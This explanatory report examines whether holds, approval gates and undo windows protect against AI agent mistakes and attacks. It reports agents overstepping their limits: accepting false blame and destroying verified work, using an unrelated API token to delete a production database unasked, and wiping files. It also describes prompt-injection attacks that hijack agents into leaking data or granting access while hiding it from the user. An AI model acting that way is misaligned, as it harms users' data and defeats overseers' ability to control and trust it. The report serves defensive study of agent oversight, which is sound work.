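Sometimes the person asking for a change is mistaken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tests how agents respond to false accusations, using 365 tasks that begin with correct work. The work is then blamed for a problem in a message, file or other part of the workspace. The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the deciding fact is in an outside system that the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

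The study uses four main measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- False confession severity is how far the agent accepts the blame, averaged over runs.
- Evidence-recognition failure is how far the agent fails to use the evidence available to it.
- Realised harm is the average share of later events that fail because of the agent's changes.
- The over-correction rate is the percentage of runs in which the agent causes any such harm.

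A language model scores the first two measures, and it agreed with expert labels in 85% of audited runs for the first and 88% for the second. The harm measures come from replaying events. In one task, the software attempts 60 secure connections to a website, which all succeed with the approved security certificate in place and fail if the agent removes it.

The over-correction rate ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Missing the evidence explained only some of the failures. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

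The study tried three remedies with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, in four agent frameworks. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. The second was a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The third was the same gate, switched on only when recent activity looked like a false confession or a failure to use evidence.

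| Remedy | False confession severity | Evidence-recognition failure | Realised harm | Over-correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 23.9 | 34.4 | 41.9% |
| Written evidence rule | 16.3 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 13.2% |
| Gate on destructive actions | 21.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 11.9% |
| Gate switched on by warning signs | 17.1 | 12.3 | 8.9 | 10.8% |

The written rule was the most effective at stopping agents from accepting blame, while the gates were slightly better at preventing damage. But the gate results don't show that waiting helps, because both gates released an action in response to evidence or a second confirmation, regardless of how much time had passed. The written rule didn't block any actions and still cut the over-correction rate by more than two-thirds, so much of the benefit probably comes from making the agent justify the change.

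A timed hold might add something if it gave a reviewer other than the accuser time to check the outside system. In the certificate task, a reviewer with access to the provider's dashboard could see during the hold whether the accusation was true.

### How many errors people notice

People reviewing an agent's work also miss many errors that nothing on the screen points out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's initial code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could inspect, test and change the code before handing it off.

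Participants readily recognised the failures that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In one silent defect, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Lack of effort explains few of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. In 35 cases, their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what the evidence meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

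If p is roughly 39%, then with the earlier example's coverage of 0.9, even an endless hold would catch about 35% of such errors. But p depends heavily on the task and the reviewer. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task and 8% in another. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

Everyday computer tasks show a similar pattern. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web-browsing agent for three tasks at once. Among completed attempts, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine when adding a pizza to a shopping cart, five of 10 when collecting recipes, and 10 of 12 when working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The tasks also differed in difficulty for the agent,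 so the figures don't isolate how well people noticed mistakes.

The aquarium mistakes show why misread instructions are hard to catch. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and nothing about that assumption looked wrong. Only two participants noticed it. The software had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and participants noticed in three of them.

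The cart was easier to check, but one participant still missed a visible mistake there. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The agent's log listed all three items, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two in the cart.

### Whether more time or a clearer display helps

Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference doesn't show that enforcing a longer delay would catch more defects, because participants chose how long to spend. Someone who suspects a defect has a reason to keep looking, and fixing it also takes time. Forcing someone who thinks the code is fine to wait another five minutes might achieve nothing.

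People seemed to look more carefully right after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. If the effect is real, holds would probably work less well on agents that are usually right, because most mistakes would come after a long series of harmless actions. In the experiment, by contrast, four of every six tasks started with faulty code.

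Participants also saw their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. More of their checks led them to recognise the defect, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but telling reviewers which errors they missed could plausibly raise p more than giving them longer to look.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested clearer displays in two further studies, each with 12 people reviewing finished runs. In the first study, participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

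The second study compared a standard record of the agent's actions with a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the supporting evidence. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With so few people, the differences in speed and accuracy could be due to chance.

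Those times give a rough idea of how long a review can take once someone is paying attention. Four minutes is far longer than Gmail's 30-second maximum, although checking the address on a single email should be much quicker than verifying web research. The participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task, so the averages might have been higher without it.

Seeing an action before it happens may also help users catch mistakes. The web-browsing agent in these studies was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues describe in *Magentic-UI* (2025). It animates upcoming browser actions, lets the user pause at any time and asks for approval before high-stakes steps. The animation helps only users who are watching, and several participants said they wanted to do something else while the agent ran.

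People who do watch may see only part of the page. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate users, so the errors were not purely honest ones. Supervising the agent made participants less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the agent's chosen path and paid less attention to the rest of the page, and four said they looked only at the item it had selected. A hold that shows only the pending action could narrow attention in the same way, which would matter most when the agent should have picked something else.

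## Experiments and attacks in which the agent read malicious content

### Why waiting does not correct the agent

Unlike a person, who may start to doubt a scam email an hour later, an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection won't doubt it after a delay, because waiting doesn't change the text it works from. A language model chooses each action based on its context, which is all the text it has received so far in the task. The planted instruction is in the context when the agent requests an action, and it is still there when the delay ends. If the software then asks the agent whether it is sure, the model reads the instruction again along with the question.

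Extra reasoning may not help either, since a deceived agent can treat the planted instruction as part of its job. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) records the reasoning of web-browsing agents under simulated attack. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, was collecting negative reviews from a website and mistook a planted notice for a step it had to complete before it could read them. The same model resisted a differently framed instruction in a related task, so its failure wasn't inevitable, but an enforced delay doesn't change how an instruction is framed.

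A hold therefore protects the user only if a reviewer notices something the agent missed. The reviewer may know more than the agent, or may not have read the planted text. A system could also use the waiting time to rerun the task without the suspicious content and check whether the agent still requests the same action.

### One email, seen in three ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's report. The report contains a planted instruction, and after reading it the agent asks to email a customer list to an address outside the company. The system holds the email for ten minutes. What a reviewer can work out in that time depends on what the screen shows.

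| What the screen shows | What the reviewer reads | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Only the action | The agent wants to send an email with an attachment | Little, unless they remember that the user asked only for a summary |
| The action and its destination | The agent wants to send the customer list to an unfamiliar outside address | Something may be wrong, although the company may email many outside addresses |
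| The action, its destination and the source of the instruction | The instruction to send the list came from the supplier's report | Nobody with the authority to ask for this email did so |

Software can easily show the action and the destination, but the source of the instruction is harder to show because a model doesn't keep a reliable record of which passage led to a request. The system can at least display the user's original request, which doesn't mention an email, beside a list of what the agent has read since.

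Sometimes even the destination looks right. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. To spot the problem, a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from and remember that the user allowed only the totals to be sent.

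### How often people recognise an injected action

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 volunteers and 120 harmful requests per display.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
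| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The reviewers' judgement, p in the earlier model, rose from 45% to 76%. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Rearranging the same facts may also have helped, but the evidence is weaker. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the rearranged display, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When spotting the harm meant following a file through several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display.

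With the two fuller displays, a typical decision took longer than Gmail's 30-second maximum, even though the volunteers were already looking at the screen. A hold of a few minutes would have been long enough for most of these decisions. Nothing in the study suggests that a hold of several hours would have led to better decisions, since the volunteers who approved harmful requests usually decided within about a minute.

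Many real approval screens resemble the weaker displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, not all of them attacks. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In another group of 80 reports, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

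People do much worse when nobody has asked them to look for attacks. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people carry out ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 8.6% of those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start said yes. Across the study, only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack.

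Some participants instead got an alert when the agent produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before they could continue working. This was the part of the study closest to a hold with a warning, but only 25.0% of these participants noticed anything unusual. Among those who saw a constant reminder beside the agent's answers, 20.0% did. The comparison between warnings is shaky because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people, while its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. But recognition was low in every group, and participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others.

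The two studies differ so much partly because their participants expected different things. The volunteers who judged requests knew that their job was to approve or deny them, and half of the requests were harmful. Li and colleagues' participants were trying to finish a task. A user who gets a notice about a held email in the middle of other work is probably more like Li and colleagues' participants. A security team that reviews held actions all day is more like the volunteers, although it would see far fewer attacks.

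### Why the agent's own account is not enough

A reviewer who asks a deceived agent what it is doing may get a misleading answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Contestants still succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts.

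The same problem affects model reviewers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that 15 current models refused 30% of harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description, but 98% when they saw the system's own record of the action. With the record, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

A model reviewer also needs some separation from the content that deceived the agent. In *ReplayRCA*, the experiment with honest mistakes, the supervisors saw everything the worker had done, which is sensible when nobody is attacking. In an injection attack, a full record could expose the reviewer to the same planted instruction. It might be safer to show the reviewer the user's request and the system's record of the pending action, and to mark any outside text as untrusted.

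### Which injected actions would have met a delay

A reviewer can judge an injected action only if the system holds it. Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the reversibility classes, tested this using 2,158 recorded agent runs from two other projects. They worked out where different rules would have paused each run to ask for approval, without running the agents again.

Of the runs, 949 contained an injected instruction and 1,209 did not. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that carried it out. They compared three main rules:

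- A high-severity rule pauses only for the most serious kinds of action.
- A read/write rule pauses for actions that change something and lets the agent read freely.
- A session-aware gate also takes account of what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, the gate treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the operator has approved every destination in advance.

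| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity rule | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |

These figures correspond to a coverage, c, of 0.31 for the high-severity rule, 0.62 for the read/write rule and 1 for the session-aware gate. The gate reaches 1 only if web reading counts as a possible leak, because all 11 cases it added to the read/write rule depend on that choice. The choice is reasonable because fetching a web page sends a request to an outside server. But when Waghmare and Sufi counted web reading as ordinary reading, the gate's score fell to 18 cases, the same as the read/write rule's.

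The test also had no pre-approved web destinations. A company that lets its agents browse freely or approves a long list of sites might therefore get lower coverage than the replay suggests.

The session-aware gate added only nine pauses in harmless runs to the read/write rule's total, but that total was already high, at about 1.6 pauses per harmless run. If each pause held the agent for ten minutes, the average harmless run would take about 16 minutes longer. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause, compared with 312 under the high-severity rule.

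Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy of a file before the agent added text to it, so that the file could be restored and the change no longer needed a pause. This removed 15 pauses, 14 of them in runs with an injected instruction, and the gate still paused all 29 attack actions. The reduction was small because only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files met the conditions for a safe restore.

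All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the analysis leaves out the 18 successful attacks that couldn't be tied to a particular action. Nobody reviewed the paused actions, so the result measures only coverage, not p or t. If reviewers approved 55% of harmful requests, as volunteers did with the short description, holding every attack action would stop fewer than half of those actions.

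### How often planted instructions succeed

Many agents now resist most planted instructions, but models differ widely. The AI security company Gray Swan runs a public tracker that tests models independently of their developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's models did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, did worst at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

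Developers also publish results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports these rates from a Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

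On a single attempt, the rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, says Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

How often attacks succeed also depends on where the agent works and what safeguards it has. For Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that attacks in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a web browser, the figure without safeguards was about 31%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but a fixed set of scenarios can't rule out attacks nobody has tried. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, in *FrontierBreach*,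 its benchmark of long office tasks.

If agents at a large company encounter 10,000 planted instructions and follow 0.2% of them, people reviewing held actions would have to find 20 harmful ones among a much larger number of ordinary ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare, so their volunteers probably did better than reviewers of a well-defended agent would.

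The few attacks that succeed against a strong model may be convincing enough to fool a second model too. With a weak model, the reviewer would see attacks more often and might stay more alert. But if planted instructions succeed most of the time, replacing the model or restricting what it can do makes more sense than relying on someone to catch each action.

### What an undo window can still repair

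If an injected action gets past the hold, whether an undo window helps depends on the type of harm. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a malicious email causes a mail agent to send a reply containing private information and then delete the evidence. If the mailbox keeps deleted messages for 30 days, the user can recover the reply and find out what leaked, but cannot undo the disclosure.

EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability with an official identifier from 2025, let planted instructions extract data without any user interaction, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). A hold on the route the data took could have allowed time to stop the leak, but an undo window would have come too late.

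Other injected actions stay reversible for a while. In a scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction leads it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. No information leaks, and the user can mark the message as unread again, but a user who finds it after the deadline will already have missed the date. A hold would be unlikely to help, since few systems would delay something as minor as marking an email as read.

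A permission change is reversible only until someone uses the new access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) shows that planted text on a web page can lead a browser agent to authorise access the user never mentioned, without any human seeing the consent screen. The account's owner can revoke the access later, but an attacker may read private files first, so a one-day window for undoing the permission may be useful for only a few minutes.

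Planted instructions can also take effect long after the agent reads them, for example through its memory, so a delay that starts at that point may expire before any harm begins.

### What can arrive during a hold

The best argument for a hold against prompt injection is that it gives other defences time to work. Automatic checks are the simplest example. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the sources of each file an agent creates and compares each pending action with the user's instruction. The monitor blocks the action if it finds a violation or lacks the evidence to decide.

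They tested the monitor with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in 120 malicious runs each.

| Agent | Harmful actions carried out without the monitor | With the monitor | Harmless tasks completed without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The monitor therefore prevented almost 90% of the harmful actions without any human review, while disrupting legitimate work only slightly. Each check typically took 24 milliseconds. The system must hold the action until the check finishes, but a ten-minute hold would help the monitor no more than a one-second hold.

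Longer holds could help when the monitor can't decide. In a test with incomplete records, its detection rate for violations that depend on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%. Blocking every unclear case also cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unclear cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. A hold of a few minutes could give that person, or a slower model, time to find the evidence.

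Warnings from outside the company need the most time. Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious email to 200 companies, and a mail provider identifies it 40 minutes later. A company that holds its agent's reply for an hour can still cancel it, even if its own reviewer saw nothing wrong, but a company with a one-minute hold will have already sent it. The longer hold raises p because it gives the company information that its reviewer didn't have. Waiting periods for new software packages rely on the same effect.

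Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models, which gives some reason to expect attackers to reuse them. Defenders who learn from one victim may therefore be able to recognise attacks on others. To act on a warning from another victim, a company would need to know which pending actions followed from the malicious content. A record like the one Hossain and colleagues' monitor keeps could let the company cancel those actions and keep the rest in the queue.

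None of these experiments measured how often an outside warning would arrive before a hold expired. That probably depends on how widely the attacker spreads the content. Someone may report a mass email within the hour, but an instruction aimed at a single company has no earlier victims to report it.

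## Incidents in which the harm was done in seconds

The experiments mostly tested whether reviewers recognise a bad action when they look at it. Incident reports add some evidence on how long people take to notice one, because they often record when someone realised what had happened, though many rely on one person's account.

### PocketOS, step by step

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, which hosts other companies' websites and databases. The fullest account comes from the founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He describes these steps:

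1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, which roughly means that a login or key wasn't the one the system expected.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk space where a service on Railway keeps its data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. For this it needed an API token, a secret code that lets a program give Railway commands on a customer's behalf. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
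4. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identification number.
5. Railway's software carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but the model generated this explanation after the deletion, and it may not reflect what led to the decision.

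Crane was watching the agent as it deleted the data, according to HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea unui agent AI*, a Romanian article that relays a report in The Guardian. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive on X. So PocketOS had an attentive reviewer, but he had almost no time to react.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane wrote that Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself, and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Early coverage therefore treated the loss as permanent. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs (2026) wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost the months of data since the old backup. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*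 (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss".

That turned out to be wrong. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had also made the backups "look unavailable" on the customer's screen. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failure or disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

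The recovery didn't undo all the harm. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had restored the three-month-old backup in the meantime, so someone presumably had to merge the recovered data with whatever customers had entered since.

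### A delay on one route and none on the other

If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a restoration link. The API, which programs use to send Railway commands, deleted it immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out commands at once. The agent also used the API, so Railway's existing delay did not protect PocketOS, and coverage on that route, as defined in the earlier model, was zero.

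A 48-hour undo window would almost certainly have let Crane restore the volume, because he raised the alarm within ten minutes. His customers might have lost access for minutes or hours, instead of working from old or reconstructed records for the weekend.

It is harder to tell whether a hold would have worked, because the request identified the volume by an ID beginning "3d2c42fb", which doesn't show that the volume held live data. Crane could have looked at the request for ten minutes and still thought it referred to a staging volume. A notice reading "delete the live PocketOS database and its backups" would have given him a much better chance of catching the mistake. So would the approval gate he proposes, in which a person has to type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email.

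A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, even with no enforced delay. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that customers could easily end up with a token that had more access than they needed.

Within days, Railway changed its API to soft-delete volumes for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups. Railway confirmed the "two-day grace period" to a customer, sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

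### The same command in April and in August

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported mistakenly deleting a volume with the same API command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*, on Railway's public support forum). Two volumes were attached in the same place, which stopped the database from starting, and antjanlaban deleted the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway's software later marked the thread "solved" because nobody had posted again, but the thread records no recovery.

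The post doesn't mention an AI agent, but it describes the same loss that PocketOS seemed to face. PocketOS got its data back after Crane's complaint drew wide attention. Railway's engineers might have been able to save antjanlaban's data too. A published undo window gives every customer the same chance to recover data, without a public campaign or special help from engineers.

By August, the same command left the data recoverable. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon tried to delete a small volume left over from a database move. The API and Railway's command-line tool both reported success, but the volume stayed on the list. After five attempts, meirelon reported a bug. Railway's support bot explained that the volume was in its 48-hour window and a restoration link had gone out by email.

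Another customer, alfer-svg, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, also concluded that deletion was broken and tried several ways to delete the volume. Both customers wanted the data gone, so there was no mistake to catch, but neither seems to have known about the window. Meirelon pointed out that the success message didn't mention it, and that a volume no longer attached to a service didn't appear on the dashboard, so there was nowhere on screen to cancel the deletion. An agent that saw the volume still listed could also misread the situation, and might well look for a more forceful way to delete it.

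The clearest rescue on the forum also dates from August. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, the Railway customer egartei5 reports accidentally deleting a live database service. The customer attached the old volume to a new service and got the website running again, then asked Railway to cancel the final deletion, due on 12 August. Railway's bot confirmed that the data was intact and pointed to the link in the administrator's email. The customer doesn't blame an agent or say which route the deletion took, but the delay before final deletion would work the same way for an agent's mistake.

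### Why 48 hours is sometimes too short

An undo window helps only if the customer finds the control and asks in time. In *Need to recover Postgres*, a customer asked for help with a 3 April deletion after the window had closed, and the data was gone. In *Database lost*, pig113-collab had noticed the problem, but the window closed before they could act. They complained that 48 hours had passed while they waited for Railway to answer.

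Customers who noticed a deletion within minutes still had trouble finding out how to undo it. shawn-gay (2026), in *Postgres DB Recovery*, asked for help a few minutes after deleting the wrong volume on 5 May and believed it was permanently gone. Railway's bot replied that the restoration link was in the account's email. thwu1, in *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*, asked for help half an hour after Claude Code deleted an entire project, but couldn't find a recovery message. Other users suggested looking for a "Deleted" tab on the dashboard.

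Having the old volume is sometimes not enough to recover the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a team found its accidentally deleted volume and attached it to a service, but couldn't get the data back. Fortunately, it was only development data.

The window also covers only some kinds of data loss. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a live volume and was told in reply that Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours but can't restore one that the customer has wiped. Recovering a wiped volume requires a backup, and backups were optional. According to Railway's documentation, restoring a backup also removes any newer ones, so the customer has to choose carefully which one to restore.

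In another thread, *Postgres volume reports ~843MB but mounted cluster is empty after major upgrade* (2026), a customer hoped that soft deletion had preserved missing data. The project deleted on 17 August had contained no volumes, so the soft-deletion window held nothing to restore. The customer's volume was still attached, and its data had disappeared some other way.

These threads are poor evidence of how often the window works, because people who find and click the link have no reason to post. They do show that a 48-hour window can leave someone much less than 48 hours of usable time. Putting a "Restore" button beside the missing database would probably help some of these customers more than adding another day to the window.

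### Other deletions by agents

In a case reported in March 2026, a delay that might have helped already existed, but the user had let the agent handle it. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to set up a second site with Terraform, which builds and removes cloud systems from a written description (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*). He started without Terraform's state file, its record of what already exists, so Terraform created duplicates. He asked the agent to clean them up and then supplied the missing file, which also listed the live site. The agent followed the file and ran a "destroy" command, which removed both sites, 2.5 years of course records and the automatic snapshots.

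Amazon's support team restored the data within about a day. Terraform can list everything it is about to destroy before it starts, and Grigorev knew that he didn't want to lose the DataTalks.Club database. A hold displaying that list would have had a good chance of preventing the deletion, provided he read it. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* quotes Grigorev's own account, in which he says there were "not enough protections to slow down destructive actions". He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive action himself, which is an approval gate.

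It would have been harder for a hold to prevent the harm in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 wiped the database of a developer's personal website. The account comes from Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab based on one Reddit post by the developer. The agent had direct access to the live database and used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. It ran Prisma's "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma empties and rebuilds a scratch database, but the agent had given it the address of the live one instead.

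The reset erased the data in all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 descriptions of software tools. Prisma didn't recreate two of the tables, because the old files it used to rebuild the database didn't include them. The agent itself reported within minutes that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources.

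The word "diff" suggests that the command only reads, so a system that holds commands with destructive names would have let it through. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to know how Prisma treats a scratch database and recognise the live database's address. The agent raised the alarm only after running the command, so its quick confession doesn't mean that a hold would have made it reconsider. An undo window would have been more reliable here, but only if it kept the old contents of the tables. Railway's soft delete for volumes, for instance, wouldn't cover tables that a program empties without deleting the volume.

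The evidence is thinner for a deletion reported on 25 September 2026 in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. A developer said in a single Reddit post, which is no longer online, that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, so even someone who noticed after ten seconds would have lost thousands of files.

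A hold could have prevented the whole deletion if the reviewer had seen which folder the agent was about to delete. An undo window could have brought the files back, but deleting files by command usually bypasses the desktop's recycle bin, so the system would have needed to save copies first. A rate limit could also have helped, depending on what it counted. With a cap of 100 files a minute, the agent would have deleted about 170 files in the same 103 seconds and needed eight hours for the rest. A limit on commands would not have slowed a single command to delete the whole folder.

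Two more reports, both from Tom's Hardware, have a similar pattern. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a clash between variables, the names that programs use to stand for values. A person can easily miss this kind of error in a command, because the variable's name may look right while its value points to the wrong folder. A hold would work better if it displayed the actual folder and its size.

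### The missing television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. The loss amounted to several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The raw footage survived, but the broadcaster, TV4, had to move the premiere from 22 November to 2027 so the season could be re-edited.

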